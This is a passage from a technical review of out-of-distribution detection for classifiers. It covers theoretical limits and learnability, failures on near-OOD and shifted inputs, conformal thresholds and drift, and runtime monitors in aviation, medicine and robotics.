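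With an overlap of 0.2, a detector that refuses 5% of known inputs must miss at least 15% of unknown ones, even if it uses the exact densities of both. The false-alarm and miss rates add up to the overlap only if the detector accepts an input whenever $p_{\text{in}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{out}}$. At other settings the sum is higher, so the miss rate at 5% false alarms may be well above 15%.

The bound concerns the overlap of the inputs themselves, and their scores can overlap much more. In the running example, where known scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 and unknown scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the scores overlap by about 0.45. Different inputs can get the same score, which can increase the overlap but never reduce it. The same is true of embeddings. Photographs of dogs and bicycles hardly overlap as images, but a network can still give them similar embeddings.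 A better network can separate them. If the images themselves are indistinguishable, the system needs more information, such as images from a second camera.

### When detection is learnable

Even if a good detector exists, a developer may have no way to find it using known inputs alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues work out when a developer can find one. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known inputs, gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the training data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

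They prove that this requires

$$\inf_h \bigl[(1-\alpha) R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $h$ is a detector combined with a classifier, $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its error rates on known and unknown inputs, and $\alpha$ is the share of unknown inputs. The right side allows a different $h$ for each group, while the left side needs one that is good at both. Suppose the overlap is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A perfect classifier that accepts everything has an $R_{\text{in}}$ of zero, and a detector that refuses everything has an $R_{\text{out}}$ of zero, so the right side is 0. By the overlap bound, the left side is at least 0.1.

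This gap prevents learning because the best decision for an ambiguous input depends on how common unknown inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. If overlap is allowed, detection is therefore learnable only for the most trivial set of detectors. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Any finite set of dog photographs is compatible with countless boundaries around the class, and an unknown class could begin right next to any of them. Fang and colleagues proved that learning fails here for detectors of limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that it can fail without that limit too, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. They then looked for assumptions that make detection learnable:

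| Assumption | Learnable with enough data | Amount of data can be fixed in advance, if known inputs fill a bounded region |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ between known and unknown inputs | yes | yes |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly | yes | yes |
| No overlap, and known inputs fill a convex region | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
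| The same, and known inputs have a density | yes | no |

If there is a gap between known and unknown inputs, the algorithm accepts an input when its distance to the nearest training example is at most $\tau$. It never accepts an unknown input, and it refuses fewer known ones as the training set grows. The algorithm uses the KNN score with $k = 1$, so a distance score is the right approach if the developer knows the size of the gap.

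But it may need an impossible amount of data. If known inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius $5\tau$ in 128 dimensions, each training example covers at most $1/5^{128}$ of the volume, so accepting even half of the known inputs would take more than $10^{88}$ examples. Real images probably vary along far fewer than 128 dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

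Fang and colleagues' positive results are also hard to use. For detectors based on fully connected networks, when known and unknown inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR images has about 7,400 digits. With one known class and finitely many inputs, detection is learnable only if the set of available detectors includes almost every conceivable one. Fang and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both class and style, and that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

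### Unknown classes that share features with known ones

Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they used dogs as the unknown class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than guessing. Fur and ears separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs have both. Training didn't require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings were among the cats'. Confidence scores can't help much here, because the network computes its logits from the same embeddings.

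Li and colleagues tested how much information the embeddings of larger networks contain by training a linear classifier to separate known from unknown embeddings, using labelled examples of both. The known data were ImageNet-1K, and the hardest unknown set was ImageNet-OOD, a collection of other ImageNet classes. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. A more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible. Still, the linear classifier had an advantage over ordinary detectors, which are not trained on the unknown class.

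The best of the six detectors Li and colleagues tried was always worse than this classifier. Much of the gap came from directions in the embedding that don't help separate known from unknown images. Using the unknown images to choose which directions to keep raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But for one vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what the unknown inputs will be therefore can't tell which directions to keep.

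Confidence-based detectors can mistake a known image for an unknown one when it has more than one correct label. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, which are all ImageNet classes, so the network divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC for separating such images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the average FPR95 of four logit scores was above 60%.

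Two of their other examples are weaker. They report that logit scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of the Textures dataset, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that many of those images show zebras, a known class. They also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and it accepted over 95% of inputs from the SNLI dataset. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so its inputs are known by the definition used here, and accepting them is correct.

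Detectors that pack the known classes tightly can still fail on near-OOD inputs. On the ImageNet-1K benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, CIDER, which uses this approach, had an AUROC of 92.2 on far-OOD images but only 69.0 on near-OOD ones, below MSP's 76.0. The best near-OOD result in that benchmark was 82.2, from ASH applied to a network trained with AugMix. Large pretrained encoders have since done better, but on the hand-checked images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, every combination of model and detector still accepted more than half of the unknown inputs at 95% TPR.

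### Known classes that look different

Covariate shift produces the opposite error, in which the detector refuses an image that the classifier could still have labelled, such as a photo of a snow-covered dog. Zhang and colleagues measure this with what they call full-spectrum detection, which adds three sets of shifted images to the known half of the ImageNet-1K test: images with corruptions such as blur and noise, images in other styles, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The unknown images stay the same, and the detector should still accept every image in the known half.

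The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. The table shows the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC, of three scores on a ResNet-50. SHE compares an embedding with patterns stored from the training data.

| Score | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 60.8 / 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 / 90.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 / 90.9 | 61.2 / 83.0 |

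Part of this drop is harmless, because the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, and refusing an image that it would have misclassified can be useful. In the tests of Krumpl and colleagues, MSP's AUROC was 23 points lower for misclassified known images than for correctly classified ones. If that gap stayed the same, the loss of accuracy would lower the overall AUROC by about 5 points. MSP's AUROC fell by 15 points on near-OOD images and 13 on far-OOD images, so most of the drop must have another cause. The network is probably also less confident about shifted images that it labels correctly.

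Zhang and colleagues object to such refusals because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and because the system withholds answers it could have got right. An engineer who has validated a system only for clear weather may prefer the refusal. The two views conflict less if the test also records whether the classifier was right about each image.

MOS, which trains the classifier with classes arranged in broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9 to 66.2 on near-OOD images. Training on images augmented with AugMix raised full-spectrum accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5% and the near-OOD AUROC of SHE from 61.2 to 69.7, so a network can improve in both robustness to shifts and detection.

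### Does sensitivity cost robustness?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that many leading detectors get their results by making the classifier less robust. They compared networks on clean images, on the same images with random noise, and on unknown images. In the table, DUL is their own method:

| Training and score | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 | ImageNet-200: clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
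|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| No outliers, energy | 96.1% | 87.4% | 32.5% | 85.2% | 74.8% | 51.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| Energy with outliers | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cut FPR95 from 42.0% to 6.6%. It hardly changed accuracy on clean images but lowered accuracy on noisy ones by almost 15 points. A developer who checked only clean images would have missed this loss. Li and colleagues found a similar loss of more than 10% when they trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers and tested it on shifted images.

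The conflict is much weaker in other settings. On ImageNet-200, a benchmark of 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure left accuracy on noisy images unchanged, though it also improved detection much less. Post-hoc scores don't change the predicted labels, so they can't cause this loss of accuracy.

The theorem behind the argument concerns outlier exposure. Let $L_{\text{out}}$ be its loss on an unknown input, which is lowest, at $\log K$, when the network divides its probability evenly over the $K$ classes. Let $d$ measure how differently networks can behave on shifted known inputs and on unknown ones. More exactly, take any two networks that the architecture allows and compare how much their class probabilities differ on each group. Then $d$ is the largest amount by which the difference on shifted inputs can exceed the difference on unknown inputs. The theorem states that

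$$\text{loss on shifted known inputs} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\Bigl[\sqrt{L_{\text{out}} - \log K}\Bigr] - 2d$$

where $C$ depends on the architecture and the two distributions. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. $L_{\text{out}} - \log K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an even split and the network's prediction. If it is small, the prediction is close to even. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two sets of probabilities by the square root of half their divergence, gives a square root of this form.
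2. Compare the trained network with one that always predicts an even split. The two nearly agree on unknown inputs. If $d$ is small, they must also nearly agree on shifted known inputs.
3. A nearly even prediction has a high loss on any input that has a correct label, including a noisy picture of a dog.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that the energy-margin loss trains models to spread their predictions evenly across classes on outliers, though it doesn't explicitly require this. Each training step on an outlier lowers the largest logit the most, which flattens the prediction.

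The theorem's left side is the classification loss, not the error rate, so it proves less than the table might suggest. If a network with ten classes gives a noisy dog a probability of 0.11 for "dog" and about 0.099 for every other class, the loss is 2.21, almost as high as the 2.30 of an even split, but the label is still right. The theorem therefore predicts lower confidence on shifted inputs, but lower accuracy only if something else makes a wrong class more probable than the right one. The bound is also uninformative when $d$ is large, as it may be if a flexible network can easily tell noisy dogs from unknown objects. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reply that unknown inputs are so varied that some will always resemble shifted known ones.

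Their measurements show that a developer can lower FPR95 somewhat without noticeably raising the error rate on noisy images. When they gave the energy-margin loss a very small weight, FPR95 fell from 20.6% to 14.7% and the error rate stayed at about 9.5%. At the largest weight, FPR95 was 6.1% and the error rate was 24.4%.

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) is meant to remove the conflict by separating uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class $k$, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$ values. The outputs (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both predict probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the standard deviation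 of the top class's probability is about 0.04 for the first and 0.12 for the second. A detector can refuse the second input because of this larger standard deviation, even though both inputs get the same label and predicted probabilities.

DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on outliers. One term in the loss rewards a wider Dirichlet distribution on them, and another penalises any change in the predicted probabilities. The network can then mark an outlier as unfamiliar without making its predicted probabilities more uniform, so the first step of the theorem's argument no longer holds.

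In the comparison above, DUL detects unknown images about as well as the other outlier methods on CIFAR-10 and keeps its accuracy on noisy images, but it still needs collected outliers. The comparison sets the threshold on clean images and measures accuracy on noisy ones before any refusals. It therefore shows that DUL preserves the labels of noisy dog images, but not whether the detector would accept those images, which a full-spectrum test would settle.

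### Deliberately altered inputs

Besides accidental changes such as noise and snow, someone may alter an input deliberately, and too slightly for a person to see. Such a change can make a detector accept an unknown object, such as a bicycle, or refuse a known one, such as a dog. Zhang and colleagues warn that adding a detector gives an attacker one more component to target, and that existing detectors are easy to defeat with such changes.

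In the running example, with a threshold of 0.355, the detector normally accepts 43% of unknown inputs and refuses 5% of known ones. If small alterations can move any score by up to 0.5 and every input is altered in the worst way, these error rates rise to 53% and 13%.

A certified detector comes with a proof that no alteration below a given size can change an input's score by more than a stated amount. If that amount is 0.5, the operator can raise the threshold to 0.855 to guarantee that the detector accepts at most 43% of unknown inputs, even after such alterations. But the detector then refuses 13% of unaltered known inputs instead of 5%. The guarantee does not cover larger alterations, and the detector can still accept unknown inputs that have not been altered at all.

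Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, is meant to make the scores harder to move, but it can worsen performance on unaltered images. The strongest version that Krumpl and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by about 21 points and average AUROC by about 18. Those tests used unaltered images, so they don't measure how much protection the training gave against altered ones. The training was also meant to keep labels stable, and a method that included altered outliers might balance protection and performance better.

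Some scores are poorly suited to detecting altered inputs. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) point out in *CADet* that deliberate alterations usually make embeddings longer. CSI multiplies similarity by length, so an alteration that lowers the similarity from 0.8 to 0.7 but raises the length from 10 to 13 would increase the score from 8 to 9.1, making the image seem more familiar. Training lengthens the embeddings of known images, but an attacker can also lengthen those of other images.

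Guille-Escuret and colleagues first tried to detect altered ImageNet images in groups, by testing whether a group came from the same distribution as the known data. With a contrastive network trained without labels, the AUROC was 70.5 for groups of three images and 99.5 for groups of twenty. With an ordinary classifier's embeddings it was 57.4 and 85.8. A deployed system rarely knows that twenty inputs belong together, so their detector, CADet, works on single images. It makes several randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the input and computes

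$$S_{\text{CADet}}(x) = m_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\, m_{\text{out}}(x)$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ measures how similar the copies are to one another, $m_{\text{out}}$ measures how similar they are to copies of known images, and $\gamma$ is a weight. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that CADet identified altered images better than earlier methods and was comparable to other detectors on new classes. That doesn't establish how it would fare against somebody who knows the score and tries to defeat it.

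### Are detectors measuring the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues believe these failures share a cause that no better score will fix, which is that the scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and a distance score measures how unusual the embedding is. A classifier can be unsure about an ordinary known image and sure about an unknown one.

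Li and colleagues extend the objection to most of the proposed remedies. Bayesian methods and ensembles, for example, estimate how much a classifier's predictions would change if it had learned from different data. With unlimited data from the known classes, this uncertainty disappears, even though the classifier still has no class for an unknown input such as a bicycle. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as they added training data.

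A "none of these" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unknown inputs in the test. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "none of these". It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

A better model of the known data does not necessarily improve detection either. Suppose that known inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0, unknown inputs come from one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the known data gives an AUROC of 85.5, because −2 and 2 get the same score. A model that wrongly places the mean of the known data far below zero gives an AUROC of 92.1, because it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar. Li and colleagues found the same effect with ResNet-50 embeddings, where a model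 that fitted the known images less well detected unknown ones better.

Known data alone is not enough to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, because that probability also depends on the density of the unknown inputs. This is the strongest objection to those who recommend methods that estimate it. As the proof by Franc, Paplham and Prusa implies, a detector without examples of unknown inputs has to rely on some indirect sign of novelty, so it is fairer to judge the detector by how good that sign is.

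Distance to the known data can be a very good out-of-distribution score. In Garov and Chaudhuri's setting, where a gap separates known from unknown inputs, it gives a detector with no misses. The dogs embedded among the cats show that a network trained on three classes may not leave such a gap, but this is a fault of the embedding more than of the distance score. Broader training improves the embedding, as Li and colleagues accept, and Barkley and colleagues got much better near-OOD results from the same Mahalanobis score just by using a larger encoder.

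Using confidence is also easier to justify when the aim is to avoid wrong answers, as under the joint rule. The objection applies fully only to systems that use confidence to identify new classes.

The reply does not guarantee that distance will work for a particular system. That depends on whether the encoder represents the features that set the unknown inputs apart, and a developer can check this only for unknown classes that someone has already collected examples of. For those classes, a linear classifier like the one Li and colleagues trained can help show whether the developer needs a better score or a different encoder.

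## Detectors in deployed safety systems

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier for skin conditions, and a patient sends in a photograph of an infection that isn't one of the conditions the classifier can label. The photograph scores below the threshold, so the system gives no label and puts it in a dermatologist's queue. The system logs the image, the score, the threshold and the model version, and later adds the dermatologist's diagnosis. Every few weeks, someone reviews the log to see how many refusals were justified and whether the same unlisted condition keeps appearing.

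The clinic can't find misses in a log of refusals, because the system answered those inputs and nobody reviewed them. It also has to check a random sample of the photographs the system accepted. If it checks 200 and finds no unknown conditions, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of accepted photographs show one.

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy et al., 2021) describes a classifier of this kind with 26 known conditions, including acne, eczema, psoriasis and melanoma. The validation set also contains more than 40 unknown conditions, among them cellulitis, canker sores and knuckle pads. Missing cellulitis can be serious because it is a bacterial infection that can spread, and a patient whose cellulitis is labeled "eczema" may go without antibiotics. Knuckle pads are harmless thickenings of the skin, so missing them matters little.

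Roy and colleagues give different errors different weights, as the joint rule does. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed case of cellulitis has a weight of 20 and a missed case of knuckle pads has a weight of 1, and that a detector receives 50 photographs of each. Missing 2 cases of cellulitis and 18 of knuckle pads gives a weighted total of 58, while missing 10 of each gives 210, even though the overall miss rate is 20% either way.

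### Setting the threshold from held-out known inputs

A network often gives its own training images higher scores than new images of the same classes. A threshold based on the training images would therefore cause more false alarms than planned, so developers set aside other known inputs for calibration. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to turn the scores of $n$ such inputs into a threshold with a guarantee. For a new input $x$, they compute

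$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \le S(x)}{n + 1}$$

The conformal p-value $p(x)$ is small when few known inputs score as low as the new one. To keep false alarms at 5%, the system refuses $x$ when $p(x) \le 0.05$. With 999 calibration scores, it refuses when at most 49 of them are as low as the new score, because $(1 + 49)/1000 = 0.05$.

The guarantee requires the known inputs to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 999 old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and the system refuses the input if its score is among the lowest 50. This argument doesn't depend on how the network computes the score, so the guarantee holds for energy, Mahalanobis distance or any other score, even one that separates known from unknown inputs poorly.

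The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have collected. An operator has only one, and its false-alarm rate may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that gives the distribution of this rate. If $\ell$ is $0.05(n+1)$ rounded down, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$. The table shows the range that contains the actual rate for 90% of calibration sets:

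| Calibration inputs | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2% to 9% |
| 999 | 4% to 6% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs a stricter rule. With 999 calibration scores, the system should refuse an input only if at most 38 of them are as low as the input's own score or lower. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 3.9%, but the system also misses more unknown inputs.

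Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Lower false-alarm rates also require more data, because the relative uncertainty depends on $n$ times the target rate. For the same relative precision, a 1% target requires about five times as many calibration inputs as a 5% target.

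### Misses and drift

The guarantee doesn't cover misses, because the calibration data contain no unknown inputs. In the running example, a threshold with 5% false alarms misses 43% of unknown inputs. If unknown inputs had the same score distribution as known ones, the system would miss 95% of them, and the false-alarm rate would still be 5%.

The guarantee also fails when known inputs drift. If fog lowers every known score in the example by 1, the same threshold refuses 26% of known inputs instead of 5%. Recalibrating on recent inputs can fix this, but only if someone first checks them for unknown inputs. If one in twenty of the new calibration inputs is unknown, the threshold falls from 0.355 to about 0.05, and the share of unknown inputs the detector accepts rises from 43% to 49%.

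An operator might look for drift by combining the p-values of many recent inputs into one test. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values are not, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually high scores, every new input looks a little suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time, and they derive a correction.

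The log can help estimate how much harm drift is causing. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a method that feeds a detector's alarms and a model of the detector's errors into an event tree, which lists what can happen to the network and how likely each outcome is.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of ordinary images and 57% of foggy ones. If it has flagged 15.4% of recent images, about 20% of all recent images were probably foggy, since $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.57 = 0.154$. If the classifier is right on 95% of ordinary images and 60% of foggy ones, its current accuracy is about 88%. A detector that is unreliable on single images can therefore still be used to estimate accuracy over thousands of them, as long as its error rates haven't changed.

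### Risk over many inputs

A low average rate can still mean that a serious miss is likely. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is unknown and that the detector misses 10% of those. The chance that any particular input is a missed unknown one is then one in 100,000. If the system processes $N$ independent inputs, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001 \times 0.1)^N$$

For 100,000 inputs, this is 63%. To reduce it to 1%, the detector could miss only about 0.1% of unknown inputs. The detector in the running example would need a threshold of about 6.2 to do that, and would then refuse almost every known input.

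The calculation treats each input as a separate encounter. A car's camera may record the same strange object in 30 consecutive frames, so the number of objects the car encounters matters more than the number of frames.

*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) argues that developers should consider expected maximum risk, the largest loss they should expect within a given number of inputs, as well as average risk. Suppose that a misclassified known input causes a loss of 1 and a missed unknown input causes a loss of 100. If the classifier gets 5% of known inputs wrong and the system misses one unknown input per 100,000 inputs, errors on known inputs add about 0.05 to the average loss per input, and missed unknown inputs add 0.001. Judged by average risk alone, the developer should work on accuracy and ignore detection.

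The expected worst loss grows with the number of inputs the system handles. Over 1,000 inputs, the chance of at least one miss is 1%, and the expected worst loss is about 2. Over 100,000 inputs, the expected worst loss is about 64. The same detector may therefore be good enough for a short trial but inadequate for a large fleet.

Vasiliuk uses this reasoning to separate cases where detection is essential from those where it is redundant. In his analysis of common image benchmarks, errors on known inputs often made up most of the overall risk. He concludes that developers should turn to improving accuracy on known inputs once detection is adequate. Whether it is adequate depends on the share of unknown inputs, so a benchmark with equal numbers of known and unknown images is of little help in judging it.

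### Monitors for landing an aircraft

The most detailed test of monitors in a safety-critical task comes from aviation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew the box around it too inaccurately, or marked something else as a runway. By this strict standard, the network failed on 20.2% of the test images.

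Three monitors could refuse an image, each for a different reason:

- The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the range for which the system was designed.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and refuses an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The network monitor looks at the logits of each detected runway and refuses the image if they fall outside the range seen with correct detections.

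The last of these is closest to the post-hoc detectors described earlier. None of the three looks for new classes, since the network has only one class, and most of what they refuse is covariate shift. The table gives shares of all test images, except in the last column, which follows from the others:

| Monitors | Errors refused | Correct results refused | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
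| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and network | 7.4% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch almost half of the network's errors, which is why Dario and colleagues call them complementary. But they also refuse 39% of the images that the network got right, so the error rate on accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The image monitor refuses 20% of the errors and 19% of the correct results, hardly better than refusing images at random. Adding it to the other two catches more errors only because the system refuses more images.

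The image monitor's thresholds also seem not to have carried over to new runways. Dario and colleagues mention a 1% cut-off as an example. If they applied it at both ends of all four measurements, the monitor would refuse at most 8% of images like those in the training set, but it refused 19% of the test images. The training set covered only 22 runways, so the new ones may have looked different, in which case the training and test images were not exchangeable.

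The image monitor did much better at what it was designed for. When Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness, it caught every error in several of the 15 conditions, though in some of these it did so by refusing every image. With the mildest noise, the network still classified 68% of the images correctly, but the monitor refused nearly all of those. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice.

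The network monitor failed in the opposite way. With the strongest noise, it refused only 6% of the errors but 46% of the correct results. One possible reason is that it examines only the runways the network has detected, so it cannot flag the most dangerous kind of failure, in which the network finds no runway at all.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use. But they judged each image separately. A real landing involves a sequence of images, and the pilot might manage without a few of them. Their image monitor was also deliberately simple. A better one might refuse fewer correct results, but they did not test one.

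According to Dario and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stresses the need for robust OOD monitoring in its guidance. It also recommends training data that represent the operational design domain, which in EASA's definition can include limits on environment, place and time of day. In line with this recommendation, Dario and colleagues removed the 36% of the original training images that did not show the aircraft within the intended range.

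Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) similarly argue in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* that accuracy on a test set can't provide the evidence required for Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest level in the general standard for functional safety. They conclude that the system also needs a way to detect and control unsafe behaviour while it is running.

### Two monitors for robots

A robot's actions affect what it sees next, so a monitor can check whether each action has the expected result. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a new signal for this. One model predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, and another works backwards from the next state to the current one. Their signal, ACTI, is the difference between how well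 the two models fit:

$$i_t = \log q_{\text{forward}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_{\text{reverse}}(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The detector compares $i_t$ with its usual value at the same point in a fault-free run and averages the deviation over 20 steps. Some movements are hard to predict in either direction even without a fault, and the subtraction was meant to cancel this shared difficulty.

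Mittag and colleagues tested ACTI in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander and a walking humanoid, with ten separately trained control programs in each. The faults were noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the observations and a stuck actuator. ACTI had an average AUROC of 95.8, the highest of 15 detectors, compared with 91.7 for the best established method based on predicting the next state. The study's further results were less favorable to the backward model.

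Mittag and colleagues also tested a simpler version with only the forward model and the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC was 0.2 points higher than the full version's, a difference that could be chance, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. They recommend the simpler version. Averaging over 20 steps instead of one had added 4 points of AUROC at medium severity, including the action had added 1, and calibrating each time step separately had added 0.9.

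They suggest that the separate calibration may already have removed the shared difficulty. The subtraction can also cancel a real warning. If a fault lowers both log-likelihoods by 3, $i_t$ stays the same, even though the forward model's log-likelihood would show the drop if used alone.

Mittag and colleagues' method of comparison matters for other studies too, because detection scores tend to change during a run even if nothing goes wrong. When they labelled the last two thirds of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. To avoid this, they compared each faulty run with a fault-free run at the same time step.

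Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, took their signal from inside the network that controls a simulated robot arm. A linear formula applied to an early layer estimates how much of the task remains. The monitor raises an alarm when this estimate exceeds the expected remainder by more than a threshold:

$$\hat{\tau}(t) - \Bigl(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Bigr) > \delta$$

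Here $T$ is the usual duration of the task. If a task normally takes 100 steps, 40% of it should remain after 60 steps. An estimate that 70% remains gives a difference of 0.3, which suggests that the robot is stuck.

This monitor had an AUROC of 96.0 for whole runs, against 89.4 for the best competing detector, on kinds of image corruption that the competitors had not trained on. It needs no examples of failures. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues altered the signal inside the network to represent more progress, the robot's actions did not change accordingly, though they tried only one layer and one size of change. For now, the signal can be used to trigger a fallback but not to correct the robot's actions directly.

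The monitor may also miss a robot that is competently doing the wrong task. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction, the early-layer estimate of progress stayed nearly the same. In a separate test with ten changed instructions, the robot reached for the original fruit every time. A version of the estimate that did respond to the instruction measured progress much less accurately.

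### Alarm fatigue and refusing less

People who receive many false alarms may stop taking them seriously, which is called alarm fatigue. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms. Mittag and colleagues set most of their thresholds to give false alarms in 5% of time steps, and a run lasts 500 or 1,000 steps, so a fault-free run has about 25 or 50 steps with an alarm, though many of these will come in groups. An operator who wants most fault-free runs to have no alarms has to calibrate the threshold on the most unusual score in each run.

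If a reviewer can wait for a batch of inputs, the system can limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $\alpha k/m$. The system then refuses the $k$ inputs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among the refusals is at most $\alpha$, on average over calibration sets. This holds even though the p-values are dependent, which invalidates Fisher's method.

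The procedure needs a large calibration set to find rare inputs. With 999 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. In a batch of 1,000 photographs with $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit $\alpha k/m$ reaches 0.001 only at $k = 10$, so the system refuses either at least ten photographs or none. If only three are unknown, it will probably accept all three. With 99 calibration scores, it refuses either at least 100 photographs or none. *A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma et al., 2025) also reports that a generalised version of the procedure tends to do worse with small calibration sets, and proposes combining several p-values to compensate.

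Zimmermann and colleagues want to reduce false alarms by training a monitor to predict when a pedestrian detector will miss somebody. The detector can work well in front of an unfamiliar building and still miss a person in a familiar street, so they trained the monitor on images for which they knew whether the detector had missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with an embedding from a DINO encoder and rejects the image if the two don't match.

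They set the threshold for 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs and left it unchanged for drawings, paintings and bad weather. The table shows the share of people that the pedestrian detector found in the images each monitor accepted:

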